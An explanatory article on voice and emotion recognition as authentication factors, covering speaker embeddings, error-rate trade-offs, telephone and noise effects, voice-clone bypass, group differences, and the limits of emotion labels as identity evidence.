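# Voice and emotion recognition as authentication factors: accuracy limits and AI voice clones

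## What is an authentication factor, and how does a machine recognise a voice?

Some banks and public services let callers prove who they are by speaking. An HSBC customer in the United Arab Emirates, for example, keys in an account number and repeats "My voice is my password" after a recorded prompt. Software compares the sound with a voiceprint, the stored numerical summary of that customer's voice. If the two are close enough, the customer gets the same services as with a PIN. If not, the caller has two more tries before the call goes to a human agent, according to HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs*. On its *Voice ID* page for British customers, HSBC says that fraudsters may steal a security number but "can't replicate your voice". Software can now produce a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, which puts that claim in question.

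Banks had a reason to look beyond the usual security questions, which prove little if a thief can buy the answers. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, told the Californian broadcaster KQED in 2024 that Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, addresses and phone numbers were readily available to criminals.

### Three kinds of proof

An authentication factor is a kind of proof of identity. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three kinds: something you know, something you have, and something you are. A password is something you know. A device that generates one-time codes is something you have. So is a printed card of codes, which NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes as a possession because the customer looks the codes up instead of memorising them. Fingerprints, faces and voices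 are things you are. *Physiological signals* (van den Broek and Spitters, 2013) traces much the same list to IBM, which had set it out almost half a century earlier.

Multi-factor authentication requires proofs of at least two different kinds. A password followed by a PIN does not qualify, since the customer knows both. The HSBC call described above does not qualify either, because the voice is its only proof. The account number only tells the bank which customer the caller claims to be, and the spoken sentence is not secret, because the bank prompts every caller with it. Wells Fargo, by contrast, told KQED that its customers must pair the voiceprint with another method. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) calls these two roles primary and subsidiary. A primary check is the usual way into a system, while a subsidiary check supports the primary one or stands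 in when it fails.

Unlike a password, which either matches or does not, a voice matches only to some degree, so somebody has to decide how much likeness is enough. Voices are also not secret. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) point out that others can often obtain biometric characteristics online or without consent. After a theft, a bank cannot replace a customer's voice as it would a PIN.

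### One comparison or thousands

Speaker verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Speaker identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a set of enrolled people for the one whose voice matches.

Suppose one comparison in a thousand between strangers wrongly counts as a match. A stranger who claims to be a particular customer then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being matched. If the bank instead compared the stranger's voice with a database of 1,000 people, the chance of at least one wrong match would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming the comparisons were independent. The bank needs only one comparison if it asks for an account number first.

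*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-set identification systems, which assign every voice to an enrolled person, even when the speaker is an impostor. One remedy is to follow identification with verification, the only step a bank call needs. The system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), which labels speakers in recordings, first picks the enrolled person with the highest score, then runs a separate verification to accept or reject that candidate.

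### From sound to decision

Before any customer enrols, developers train a neural network on recordings of many people so that it turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Embeddings of one person's voice should be close together, and those of different people far apart. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow from a common centre. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) relies on TitaNet, a network trained with an additive angular loss. This loss penalises the network unless a recording's arrow points closer to its own speaker's direction than to any other speaker's, by a set margin of angle. A network trained this way on thousands of speakers can usually separate new people too, so the bank need not retrain it for each customer.

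The numbers reflect both anatomy and habit. HSBC tells customers that its software checks over 100 traits, including the size and shape of the mouth, how fast a person speaks and which words they emphasise. In a neural embedding, individual numbers need not correspond to individual traits. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) assumes that embeddings encode both vocal-tract length and personal ways of talking, and therefore hypothesises that they also capture family resemblance. If they do, it is harder for the bank to distinguish a customer from a sibling than from a stranger, even when the sibling isn't imitating the customer.

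Enrolment creates the voiceprint. An HSBC customer first proves identity with the existing security number or PIN, then says the sentence up to five times. The network computes an embedding from each recording, and the system keeps these embeddings, or an average of them, as the reference. Every later check therefore depends on the identity check at enrolment. If a fraudster who has stolen the PIN enrols first, the system will accept the fraudster's voice in later checks because it matches the stored reference.

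On a later call the network computes a fresh embedding, from a few seconds of speech in many systems. The tests in *ReDimNet2+* (2026), which presents a recent embedding network, use four-second windows. The program then measures the angle between the new arrow and the stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows in opposite directions, with other angles falling in between. Real embeddings commonly have a hundred or more entries, but this example uses two. If the voiceprint is (3, 4) and the new call is (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A call with embedding (4,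 −3) would have a similarity of (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

A similarity score can be interpreted only by comparing it with what genuine callers and impostors typically score. A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96 per cent chance that the caller is genuine. In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and accepts the caller if the score is at or above it.

### What the threshold trades away

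A hypothetical trial has ten genuine calls and ten calls from impostors who claim to be the customer but speak in their own voices. All the scores are invented.

- Genuine calls: 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49
- Impostor calls: 0.63, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.05

The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The false match rate (FMR), which some papers call the false acceptance rate, is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

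| Threshold | Impostors accepted | FMR | Genuine callers rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. At a threshold of 0.56, the system accepts 10 per cent of impostors and rejects 10 per cent of genuine customers. This shared rate is called the equal error rate (EER). With a limited set of scores, the two rates may never be exactly equal, in which case researchers use the point where they are closest.

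The EER is useful for comparing systems because it reduces the trade-off to one number, but it is a poor guide to where a bank should set its threshold. *Enkidu* (2025), a study of protecting recordings against voice deepfakes, sets its decision threshold at the EER point, which is reasonable for an experiment. An operator protecting money will normally want fewer false matches than that and will accept more false non-matches, since a rejected customer can try again or talk to an agent. In the invented trial, a threshold of 0.65 is enough to stop all ten impostors, but it also rejects two genuine calls. Another system with the same 10 per cent EER might have to reject three genuine calls, or six, to stop every impostor.

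Retries also change the chances of error. If both error rates were 10 per cent and each attempt were independent, a customer allowed three tries would fail all of them in only one call in a thousand, while an impostor would succeed at least once in 27 per cent of calls (1 − 0.9³). Both effects are weaker in practice because attempts within one call are not independent, since a bad line or a heavy cold affects all three. Even so, published error rates per attempt understate an impostor's chance of success over several tries.

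The two error rates are also easy to misread because false acceptances are a share of impostor attempts, while false rejections are a share of genuine ones. Take 10,000 calls of which ten come from impostors, with one attempt each and both error rates again at 10 per cent. The system admits one impostor and rejects the other nine, along with 999 genuine customers. An agent who assumes that a rejected caller is genuine will usually be right, so the fallback check is important for catching the nine impostors.

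Finally, a small test with no false matches is weak evidence of a low FMR. Even if the true FMR were 26 per cent, ten impostors would all be rejected about one time in twenty. To support a claimed rate of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need roughly 30,000 independent impostor attempts with no false matches.

### Fixed phrases and ordinary talk

HSBC's service is a fixed-phrase system. The customer says the same set words at enrolment and on every call, so the software compares the same words each time and can decide quickly. A representative of the supplier Nuance told Banking Exchange that such a check takes no more than two seconds. The phrase hardly works as a password in the Emirates version. HSBC tells customers that the system may accept a slightly different phrase because it assesses how they speak, not what they say.

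A passive system checks the voice during ordinary conversation, so the customer has nothing to do. The network has to recognise the speaker whatever the words, which is a harder task. Fidelity, the American investment company, says its MyVoice system verifies callers in the first few moments of a call. Speech Technology's *Barclays Deploys Nuance Voice Biometrics Solution* describes an early example at Barclays' wealth management arm. The system compared the customer's voice over 20 to 30 seconds of conversation with an agent, then silently signalled to the agent that the customer had passed.

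Each design is vulnerable to a different attack. A recording of the customer saying the right sentence may be enough to fool a system that uses a fixed phrase, but not one that asks for new words each time. A single recorded sentence is less useful against a passive system, since the attacker must keep up a conversation, but almost any speech by the customer can be used as material for imitating their voice. Kamel and colleagues report that deployed systems often combine the two, with passive checks for routine business and a prompted phrase for large transactions.

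### Why a low error rate does not rule out imitation

The impostors in the invented trial were zero-effort impostors, meaning that they claimed another person's identity but did not try to imitate the voice. Standard accuracy tests also use zero-effort impostors, so FMR measures how often the software finds two people's natural voices similar enough to match. Testing with strangers' natural voices, however extensive, cannot show how a clone will score.

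If a clone in the same trial scored 0.79, the system would accept it at a threshold of 0.70, even though the measured FMR there was zero. The bank would have to raise the threshold to 0.80 to reject the clone, and it would then also reject six of the ten genuine calls. A clone is made to sound like the target, and the network measures that likeness, so there is no reason to expect its scores to fall among those of strangers. One reason NIST gives for restricting biometrics is that FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

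Real systems show the same gap. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes a verifier with an EER of 2.5 per cent against ordinary impostors. The EER rose above 50 per cent when the most effective synthetic and converted speech replaced those impostors, which means that the typical fake scored higher than the typical genuine recording. These were the worst attacks in the set, but the verifier's vulnerability to them could not be seen from the 2.5 per cent figure.

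For this reason, *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), the plan for a research competition on verification under attack, defines three EERs. The first is computed from genuine callers and zero-effort impostors, the second from genuine callers and fake speech, and the third from all the recordings pooled. The pooled EER depends on how many fakes the organisers include, so it can look reassuringly low when there are few. A more direct measure for voice clones is the bypass rate, the share of cloned recordings that a speaker verification system accepts as the target.

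Fake speech can reach the system by two routes. In a presentation attack, the attacker plays it to the microphone, for instance from a loudspeaker held to a phone. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the audio directly into the digital channel, bypassing the microphone. Either route can carry a clone or a replay, which is a recording of something the customer really said. Loudspeakers and rooms leave marks on sound that injected audio lacks. A spoofing detector, which is software that assesses whether speech is live and human, can look for these marks. A phone bank would find it hard to tell the routes apart by other means, because it doesn't control which handset or microphone customers use.

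Both attacks target a machine, but many frauds with cloned voices involve no speaker verification. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of company executives. Kamel and colleagues cite the case as a sign that weaknesses in voice authentication can now be exploited in practice, but the fraud deceived a person, so a better voice-matching system at a bank would not have helped.

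### Emotion as a further signal

Affect recognition software automatically infers a person's emotional state from voice, face, body signals or behaviour. For speech, it typically measures features such as pitch, loudness and tempo, and a model trained on labelled examples converts these measurements into a category such as anger or a level of stress. The output estimates how the speaker feels, or how the speaker sounds to whoever labelled the examples. Researchers have proposed two uses for affect recognition in authentication.

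Emotion can be used as a sign of identity, on the theory that people differ in how they respond emotionally. Tulceanu's 2012 paper, *Comprehensive Brainwave Authentication Using Emotional Stimuli*, proposed emotions as credentials. Volunteers recalled personal episodes of emotions such as fear, pride and love while electrodes recorded their brain activity, but only three people produced valid data. *Adaptive Continuous Authentication System Based on the User's Emotional and Contextual State* more modestly uses emotion only as context. Its system estimates the user's state first and then adjusts the identity check to it, since people behave differently when they are upset.

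The other proposed use is to detect coercion or deceit. If a customer phones the bank under threat from a criminal, the voice is genuine, so even a perfect speaker verification system would accept the call. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) wanted authentication to detect stress for this reason, though in *Chill-Pass* they measured bodily responses to music rather than speech. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Voice analysis aims to spot phone scams* (2012), researchers at Nagoya University and Fujitsu found that pitch and tone flatten in the high-frequency range when distressing news overwhelms a person, and they built a detector to warn potential victims of bank-transfer scams. Because the software was meant to protect a genuine customer from a caller, it did not verify identity.

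## How accurate is voice recognition when nobody is attacking it?

Speaker verification is almost perfect on VoxCeleb1-O, the test that researchers quote most often. The test is a fixed list of paired clips from online videos of celebrities, and a system has to decide whether the same person is speaking in both clips. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, Li, Cheng and Li (2025) reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.12 per cent, which means their system wrongly accepted about one in 830 impostor attempts and wrongly rejected the same share of genuine ones. They took a large network that had already learned general features of speech from 4.5 million hours of unlabelled recordings and trained it to tell speakers apart. The EER was 0.55 per cent on VoxCeleb1-H, a harder list that pairs people of the same sex and nationality.

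A bank's callers speak over a narrowband phone channel from wherever they are, and often say only a few words, unlike celebrities in a studio interview.

### Telephone speech

NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. It supplies the recordings, and outside teams submit their systems' scores. Eleven teams took part in the 2024 round, SRE24, according to *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025). SRE24 was still the latest round when Singer, Greenberg and colleagues published *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2026). The speakers spoke Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English, some on the telephone and some in videos. Enrolment recordings lasted 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and test recordings lasted roughly 5 to 60 seconds.

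*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, describes two entries by a joint team from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team had an EER of 3.60 per cent when it could train on any data, and 5.96 per cent when it could use only the data NIST allowed. Both entries combined the scores of five systems, and the best single system had an EER of 4.42 per cent. At 3.60 per cent, about one stranger in 28 is accepted, which is 30 times the rate of the VoxCeleb record.

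Different teams built those systems, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a single publicly available network on both tests. The network had an EER of 0.76 per cent on VoxCeleb1-O. On SRE24 its EER was 8.06 per cent, even after the team had fine-tuned it on telephone calls.

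Voice recognition is harder over the telephone for several reasons. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which discards everything above 4 kHz, while most research recordings use twice that rate. Most large collections of training speech come from online video. SRE24 also paired telephone enrolments with video tests, and enrolments in one language with tests in another. In a later version of the unrestricted Johns Hopkins–MIT system, the EER was 2.98 per cent when both recordings came from the same kind of source and 3.77 per cent when they did not. A change of language had a smaller effect, raising the EER from 3.16 to 3.59 per cent. Mismatch explains only some of the difficulty, because even matched recordings gave an error rate far above VoxCeleb's. *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021) describes an older NIST baseline that had EERs of 4.4 to 4.7 per cent on telephone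 conversations alone.

A bank may do better than this because it can tune its system on its own calls and ask for the same sentence every time, but it may do worse if its customers call from streets and cars.

### One system, eleven settings

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested how well good VoxCeleb results carry over to other settings. It ran 18 publicly available systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings, grouped into 11 scenarios such as short clips, distant microphones, unfamiliar accents and overlapping talkers. The best system, which uses the same pretrained network as the VoxCeleb record holder, averaged an equal error rate of 9.96 per cent.

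That average does not predict how a bank's system would perform, because several scenarios are much harsher than a phone call and the researchers did not tune the systems to any of them. It does show how much a benchmark result depends on whether the test material resembles the training data. Fourteen of the systems had been trained on clips of VoxCeleb speakers. Their mean EER was 2.24 per cent on VoxCeleb tests and 16.09 per cent on CN-Celeb, a comparable collection of Chinese media speech. The Chinese clips may simply be harder, but training on them helps a great deal. Li and colleagues got an EER of 4.67 per cent on CN-Celeb with a model they had trained on that collection.

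Shangguan and colleagues also report a cost that penalises false matches more heavily than the EER does, which is closer to what a bank cares about. With their settings it works out as

cost = FNMR + 19 × FMR

at whichever threshold makes the total smallest. Rejecting everybody costs 1. The leading system's average was 0.361, roughly what a system would incur if it accepted 1 per cent of impostors and rejected 17 per cent of genuine speakers (0.17 + 0.19 = 0.36).

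### Short utterances, noise and phone codecs

A short clip contains few speech sounds, so the embedding depends heavily on which words the caller said. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used embedding network, on VoxCeleb1 test clips cut to different lengths. The EER rose from 2.05 per cent on full-length clips to 5.39 per cent at two seconds, 12.82 per cent at one second and 26.83 per cent at half a second.

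HSBC's sentence takes about two seconds to say. The two-second figure probably overstates the problem for a fixed phrase, because Zhao and colleagues compared different words, whereas an HSBC customer repeats the enrolled ones. The figure applies more directly to passive systems, which should wait for several seconds of speech before deciding. More enrolment speech does not always help. Greenberg and colleagues found that some SRE24 systems did better with three ten-second enrolment recordings than with three one-minute recordings.

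*InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent source on noise, compression and several other conditions. The benchmark covers 12 encoders (networks that turn speech into embeddings) in 17 experiments on six collections of speech, totaling about 12 million scored comparisons.

The benchmark's averages can mislead because five of the 12 encoders were not trained to tell speakers apart. They are general speech networks whose internal features the benchmark averages over time. Across all the experiments, the seven speaker-trained encoders had mean EERs between 9.8 and 18.1 per cent, while the other five had between 33.1 and 41.5 per cent. The group means are about 12 and 37 per cent. The mean for all 12 is 22 per cent, nearly double the figure for the encoders that a bank might plausibly use. Changes between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute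 rates.

In clean recordings the average across the 12 encoders was about 11 per cent. The researchers then added noise at 5 decibels, a level at which the speech has about three times the power of the noise. Steady hiss raised the average to between 16 and 18 per cent, environmental noise to 20 per cent and other people's talk to between 34 and 35 per cent. The labels for the last two are not fully reliable, since the older code drew both from the same folder of sounds. Real meeting recordings in *OpenSVBench* still support the finding about competing voices. In one collection the mean EER was 4.8 per cent where speakers overlapped lightly and 17.6 per cent where they overlapped heavily, and in another it rose from 14.8 to 30.0 per cent. A second voice is a special problem because the network picks up the identity of both people, so a television in the background is worse for a customer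 than a humming fan.

Phone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, reduced accuracy less in *InterBias-SV*. The average EER was 10.8 per cent without compression, 11.7 per cent with G.711, a standard telephone codec, and 12.7 per cent with the old GSM mobile codec. Losing a tenth of the 20-millisecond packets in both recordings raised the average only to 12.0 per cent. Villalba and colleagues found no significant difference between networks trained with and without simulated codecs.

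Other researchers are less optimistic. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known systems under many kinds of stress in their *SVeritas* benchmark, and found that codec compression and changes of language and age were among the conditions that substantially reduced accuracy. *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations* (Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues, 2025) also found that four leading models all got worse under mismatched conditions. Mismatch may explain some of the disagreement. Two recordings distorted by a codec in the same way remain comparable, but a customer who enrols on a landline and later calls through an internet app gives the system recordings with different distortions.

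### Ageing and illness

Voices change with age, but a voiceprint stays the same unless the bank updates it. The effect looks small over a few years. In *InterBias-SV*, the average EER on VoxCeleb clips was 16.8 per cent for pairs with no required time gap, and between 17.6 and 18.0 per cent for gaps of one, three and five years. The dates are when each video was published, so they only roughly indicate when the person spoke. In *OpenSVBench*, ageing was not among the six hardest of the 11 scenarios. Still, Baali and colleagues count age mismatch as a weakness, so a bank would be unwise to trust a voiceprint for decades without renewing it.

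There is little evidence on how illness affects accuracy. Kamel and colleagues tested recordings of people with dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred. The average EER was 32.7 per cent for severe cases and 31.8 per cent for healthy speakers in the same collection. Errors were so high even for healthy speakers that the recordings can't show much about how dysarthria affects accuracy.

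Neither *InterBias-SV* nor *OpenSVBench* tests the effect of colds or sore throats, which a bank's callers would often have. Whispering is a rough approximation of losing one's voice, because the vocal folds stop vibrating. *InterBias-SV* reports an average EER of 20.9 per cent when the enrolled voice was normal and the later one whispered, compared with 14.8 per cent for two normal recordings. A customer with laryngitis will probably have to speak to an agent instead.

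### A frightened or angry caller

Emotion changes pitch, loudness, tempo and the tension of the vocal folds, all of which can affect an embedding. Customers usually enrol when they are calm, but they may call the bank just after losing money.

The emotion experiment in *InterBias-SV* used RAVDESS, a collection in which actors speak with prescribed emotions. Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *X-vectors Meet Emotions*, using a network trained to tell speakers apart. One of their three collections contains natural speech from podcasts.

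| Enrolled voice | Later voice | EER, acted speech (Kamel and colleagues) | EER, podcast speech (Pappagari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Neutral | Happy | 21.0% | 11.6% |
| Neutral | Sad | 20.0% | 11.9% |
| Neutral | Angry | 23.8% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | Fearful | 25.6% | not tested |
| Happy | Happy | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Angry | Angry | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| Fearful | Fearful | 19.1% | not tested |

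With acted speech, the average EER tripled when speakers enrolled in a neutral voice and were tested in a fearful one. It was 19.1 per cent when both recordings were fearful, so the mismatch seems to add to the existing difficulty of matching fearful speech. The effect was smaller in the podcast results, where anger in the later recording raised the EER by about four percentage points. Two angry recordings were no easier to match than a neutral one and an angry one.

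The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The acted figures include the five encoders without speaker training, and the benchmark's published results do not include the lists of pairs, so outsiders cannot check whether the neutral and fearful comparisons used similar speakers and sentences. The choice of pairs evidently matters, because in a second *InterBias-SV* experiment with the same collection and the same 12 encoders, the average EER before any noise was 5.4 per cent for neutral speech and only 7.3 per cent for fearful speech.

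That second experiment was designed to find out whether problems simply add up. The researchers predicted the error for two conditions together as

predicted EER = EER(first condition) + EER(second condition) − EER(neither)

For fearful speech with loud talk in the background, this gives 7.3 + 34.3 − 5.4 = 36.2 per cent. The measured average was 40.1 per cent, and the result for the speaker-trained encoders alone was about nine points above the prediction for them. Across all combinations of emotion and noise, those encoders averaged less than one point above prediction, but individual results ranged from six points below to 14 above. A bank that tests its system separately on frightened callers and on noisy lines could therefore miss how badly the system handles a frightened caller on a noisy line.

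Fear makes a voice identity check less reliable, whether or not software can label the fear correctly. This is a problem for using voice to protect people under duress.

### Differences between groups

Baali and colleagues report EERs by sex, age and ethnicity. In a set of 102 speakers, all six systems they tested did slightly better on women than on men. In a larger set, the pattern depended on age. ReDimNet, one of the strongest systems, had an EER of 13.8 per cent for teenage girls and 4.5 per cent for teenage boys, but 3.7 per cent for women in their twenties and 6.6 per cent for men in their twenties. For people over 70, its EER was 1.6 per cent for women and 8.9 per cent for men, though that group included only 17 women.

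Differences between ethnic groups were also inconsistent. The same system had a higher EER for Black women than for white women (2.3 against 1.4 per cent) but a lower one for Black men than for white men (1.5 against 1.9 per cent). The figures for Black speakers come from 13 women and five men, too few to support a general claim about either group.

Accent is a larger problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *OpenSVBench*, even the leading systems had EERs of about 20 to 22 per cent in the accent and dialect scenario. Training data clearly matter. One system trained on a Chinese collection had an EER of 12.0 per cent on that collection's dialects and 28.9 per cent on accented English.

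Noise may also widen the gaps. Kamel and colleagues found an average difference between the sexes of 0.9 percentage points in clean speech and up to 4.9 points with background talk, though neither sex consistently did worse. But they had only 555 noisy comparisons per group, against 5,000 clean ones, and small samples produce larger differences by chance.

Comparing EERs can also hide unfairness, because each group's EER is measured at the threshold where that group's two error rates are equal, while a bank normally applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose every score in the earlier invented trial, both genuine and impostor, were 0.08 lower for customers with a certain accent. Their EER would still be 10 per cent, but at the bank's threshold of 0.56 the system would reject two of their ten genuine calls instead of one. To detect this, a bank has to measure both error rates for each group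 at the threshold it uses.

### Twins and other relatives

Standard tests mostly pair strangers, and some strangers are easy to tell apart. When Li and colleagues restricted the pairs to people of the same sex and nationality, the EER more than quadrupled. Relatives can also share anatomy and an upbringing, and they are more likely than strangers to know the answers to a customer's security questions.

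In 2017 the BBC technology programme Click tested HSBC's voice recognition service. Its reporter Dan Simmons enrolled, and his non-identical twin, Joe, then telephoned the bank and imitated him. Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth attempt. He could see the balance and recent transactions, and the system offered him a transfer between accounts, but he could not withdraw money.

The brothers' test is most useful as a warning about retries. If each of Joe's attempts had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, he would have had a 49 per cent chance of getting in within eight tries, but only 22 per cent within three, the limit HSBC now describes to its customers in the Emirates. One pair of brothers is too few to establish an error rate, and Joe was not a zero-effort impostor.

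### Searching for an unknown caller

All the error rates so far concern one comparison at a time. Suppose a bank has a very good system with an FMR of one in 10,000, and a million enrolled customers. A stranger who claims one particular account has a 0.01 per cent chance of passing. If the caller gives no name and the bank searches everybody, the expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

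If the caller is a customer, the search will usually return the right person along with about 100 wrong ones. The bank could pick the match with the highest score, but with that many strangers above the threshold, the right person will not always rank first, especially on a bad line. A caller who is not a customer will still match about 100 people.

The bank would need an FMR of one in ten million to expect only one false match in every ten searches. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million independent impostor attempts without a false match. The stricter threshold would also reject more genuine customers. A larger customer base is also more likely to contain the caller's brother or sister.

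A short list produces fewer false alarms. If the bank compares each call with the voices of 100 known fraudsters, the same FMR gives about one false alarm per 100 calls. That may be tolerable if an alarm only prompts an agent to ask more questions, but a bank that takes 10,000 calls a day would still wrongly suspect about 100 customers daily.

Voice recognition is therefore much less reliable for identifying an unknown caller than for checking a claimed identity. If the caller gives an account number, the software only has to check the voice against one customer's. Without an account number, it has to pick the caller out of a million candidates by voice alone, and its error rates on telephone speech are well above the one in 10,000 assumed here.

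## Can a person's emotion identify them?

Emotion by itself cannot identify a person. A biometric characteristic has to stay much the same in one person and differ between people, as the size of the vocal tract does. A customer's emotion may change within a single call, and at any moment thousands of other customers feel the same way. Psychologists call emotion a state because it passes, and identification needs a lasting characteristic, which they call a trait.

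People differ in temperament and in how they show their feelings. One customer shouts when angry, while another goes quiet. These habits are traits and might help to tell people apart, but the system would then be identifying the customer by the habit rather than by the anger. Most proposals for emotion-based authentication depend on a stable trait of this kind, or on the voice itself.

### How much can an emotion label reveal?

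Information theory measures the gap in bits. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. Speech emotion software commonly chooses among eight labels: neutral, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, contemptuous and surprised. A choice among eight carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Singling out one person in 10,000 takes

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

Even if each of the eight emotions belonged permanently to an eighth of the bank's 10,000 customers, and the software never made a mistake, one label would still leave 1,250 candidates. Five labels would provide 15 bits only if each added new information about the caller's identity, but five labels from one angry call mostly repeat the same information.

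In real speech, an emotion label carries less than the maximum of three bits on average, because some emotions are much more common than others. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) show how often emotion labels occur in a large set of podcast clips. About 45 per cent of the clips with one of the eight labels are neutral, a quarter are happy and fewer than 2 per cent are fearful. With those frequencies, the average is a little over two bits.

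Most of those bits describe the caller's situation. The part that concerns identity is

information about identity = H(emotion) − H(emotion, once the person is known)

where H is the average number of bits in a label. If every customer had the same mix of moods, knowing the person would not help to predict the emotion. The two terms would be equal, and the label would reveal nothing about identity.

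Emotion does no better at checking a claimed identity. Suppose a customer enrolled in a neutral voice, the bank accepts only neutral callers, and 45 per cent of all calls sound neutral. If customers and impostors have the same mix of moods, the bank accepts 45 per cent of impostors and rejects 55 per cent of genuine callers. Whichever emotion the bank requires, the two error rates add up to 100 per cent, as they would if it accepted callers at random.

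### How software learns to label emotion

Emotion software learns from the judgments of listeners. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) describe the largest English collection in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*. It took ten years to build and contains 409 hours of speech from more than 3,600 people. The researchers cut podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because listeners need some context but the emotion may change during a longer clip. At least five raters listen to each clip, choose its main emotion, add any others they notice, and rate its valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong).

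The main emotion that gets the most votes from raters normally becomes the label. The label reflects how the speaker sounded to strangers, which may not be how the speaker felt. If a frightened person sounds calm, the raters will probably choose "neutral", and the software will learn to do the same.

Older speech collections used actors, who often exaggerate. Shi, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning*, trained and tested one design on both acted and natural speech. It scored 79.9 per cent on four emotions in a collection of acted dialogues and 41.5 per cent on eight emotions in natural podcasts. Acting explains only part of the drop, because choosing among eight emotions is harder than choosing among four, but a bank should not expect the higher figure on its calls.

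Current systems usually analyse the words as well as the sound. In *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), pretrained networks turn the audio into numbers. A speech recogniser also transcribes the audio, and a language network turns the transcript into numbers. Another network combines the two sets of numbers and gives each emotion a probability. The full system merges 14 such models, most of which use both sound and text. The team also trained the system on how the raters' votes were split between emotions. When they trained four of the models on only the label with the most votes, the models' scores fell by an average of 8 per cent.

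### The 2025 challenge on natural speech

A competition at Interspeech 2025, a speech research conference, provides the clearest evidence of accuracy on natural speech. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. One of the competition's two tasks was to assign one of the eight emotions to each of the 3,200 podcast clips in the test set. There were 400 clips of each emotion, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

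The organisers ranked entries by macro-F1. For each emotion, precision is the share of clips given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of clips deserving the label that receive it. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over the eight emotions. It prevents a system from scoring well by recognising only the common ones.

The organisers' baseline system scored 32.9 per cent. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won with 43.2 per cent. Their accuracy was also 43.2 per cent, so the winning entry mislabelled more than half the clips. *ABHINAYA*, by Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), reports a fourth-place score of 41.8 per cent, which rose to 44.0 per cent after the team finished training one of its models. The best score in a similar contest a year earlier was about 35 per cent, so progress had been quick.

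Dutta and colleagues also published F1 scores for each emotion on a balanced validation set. The table shows these scores for the full system, their best audio model, and a language model given only the automatic transcript.

| Emotion | Audio only | Transcript only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 62.9% | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| Sad | 51.5% | 40.7% | 55.6% |
| Angry | 50.6% | 32.5% | 51.5% |
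| Surprised | 37.3% | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Neutral | 37.1% | 31.2% | 40.3% |
| Disgusted | 31.5% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| Fearful | 16.8% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| Contemptuous | 13.7% | 22.4% | 22.9% |

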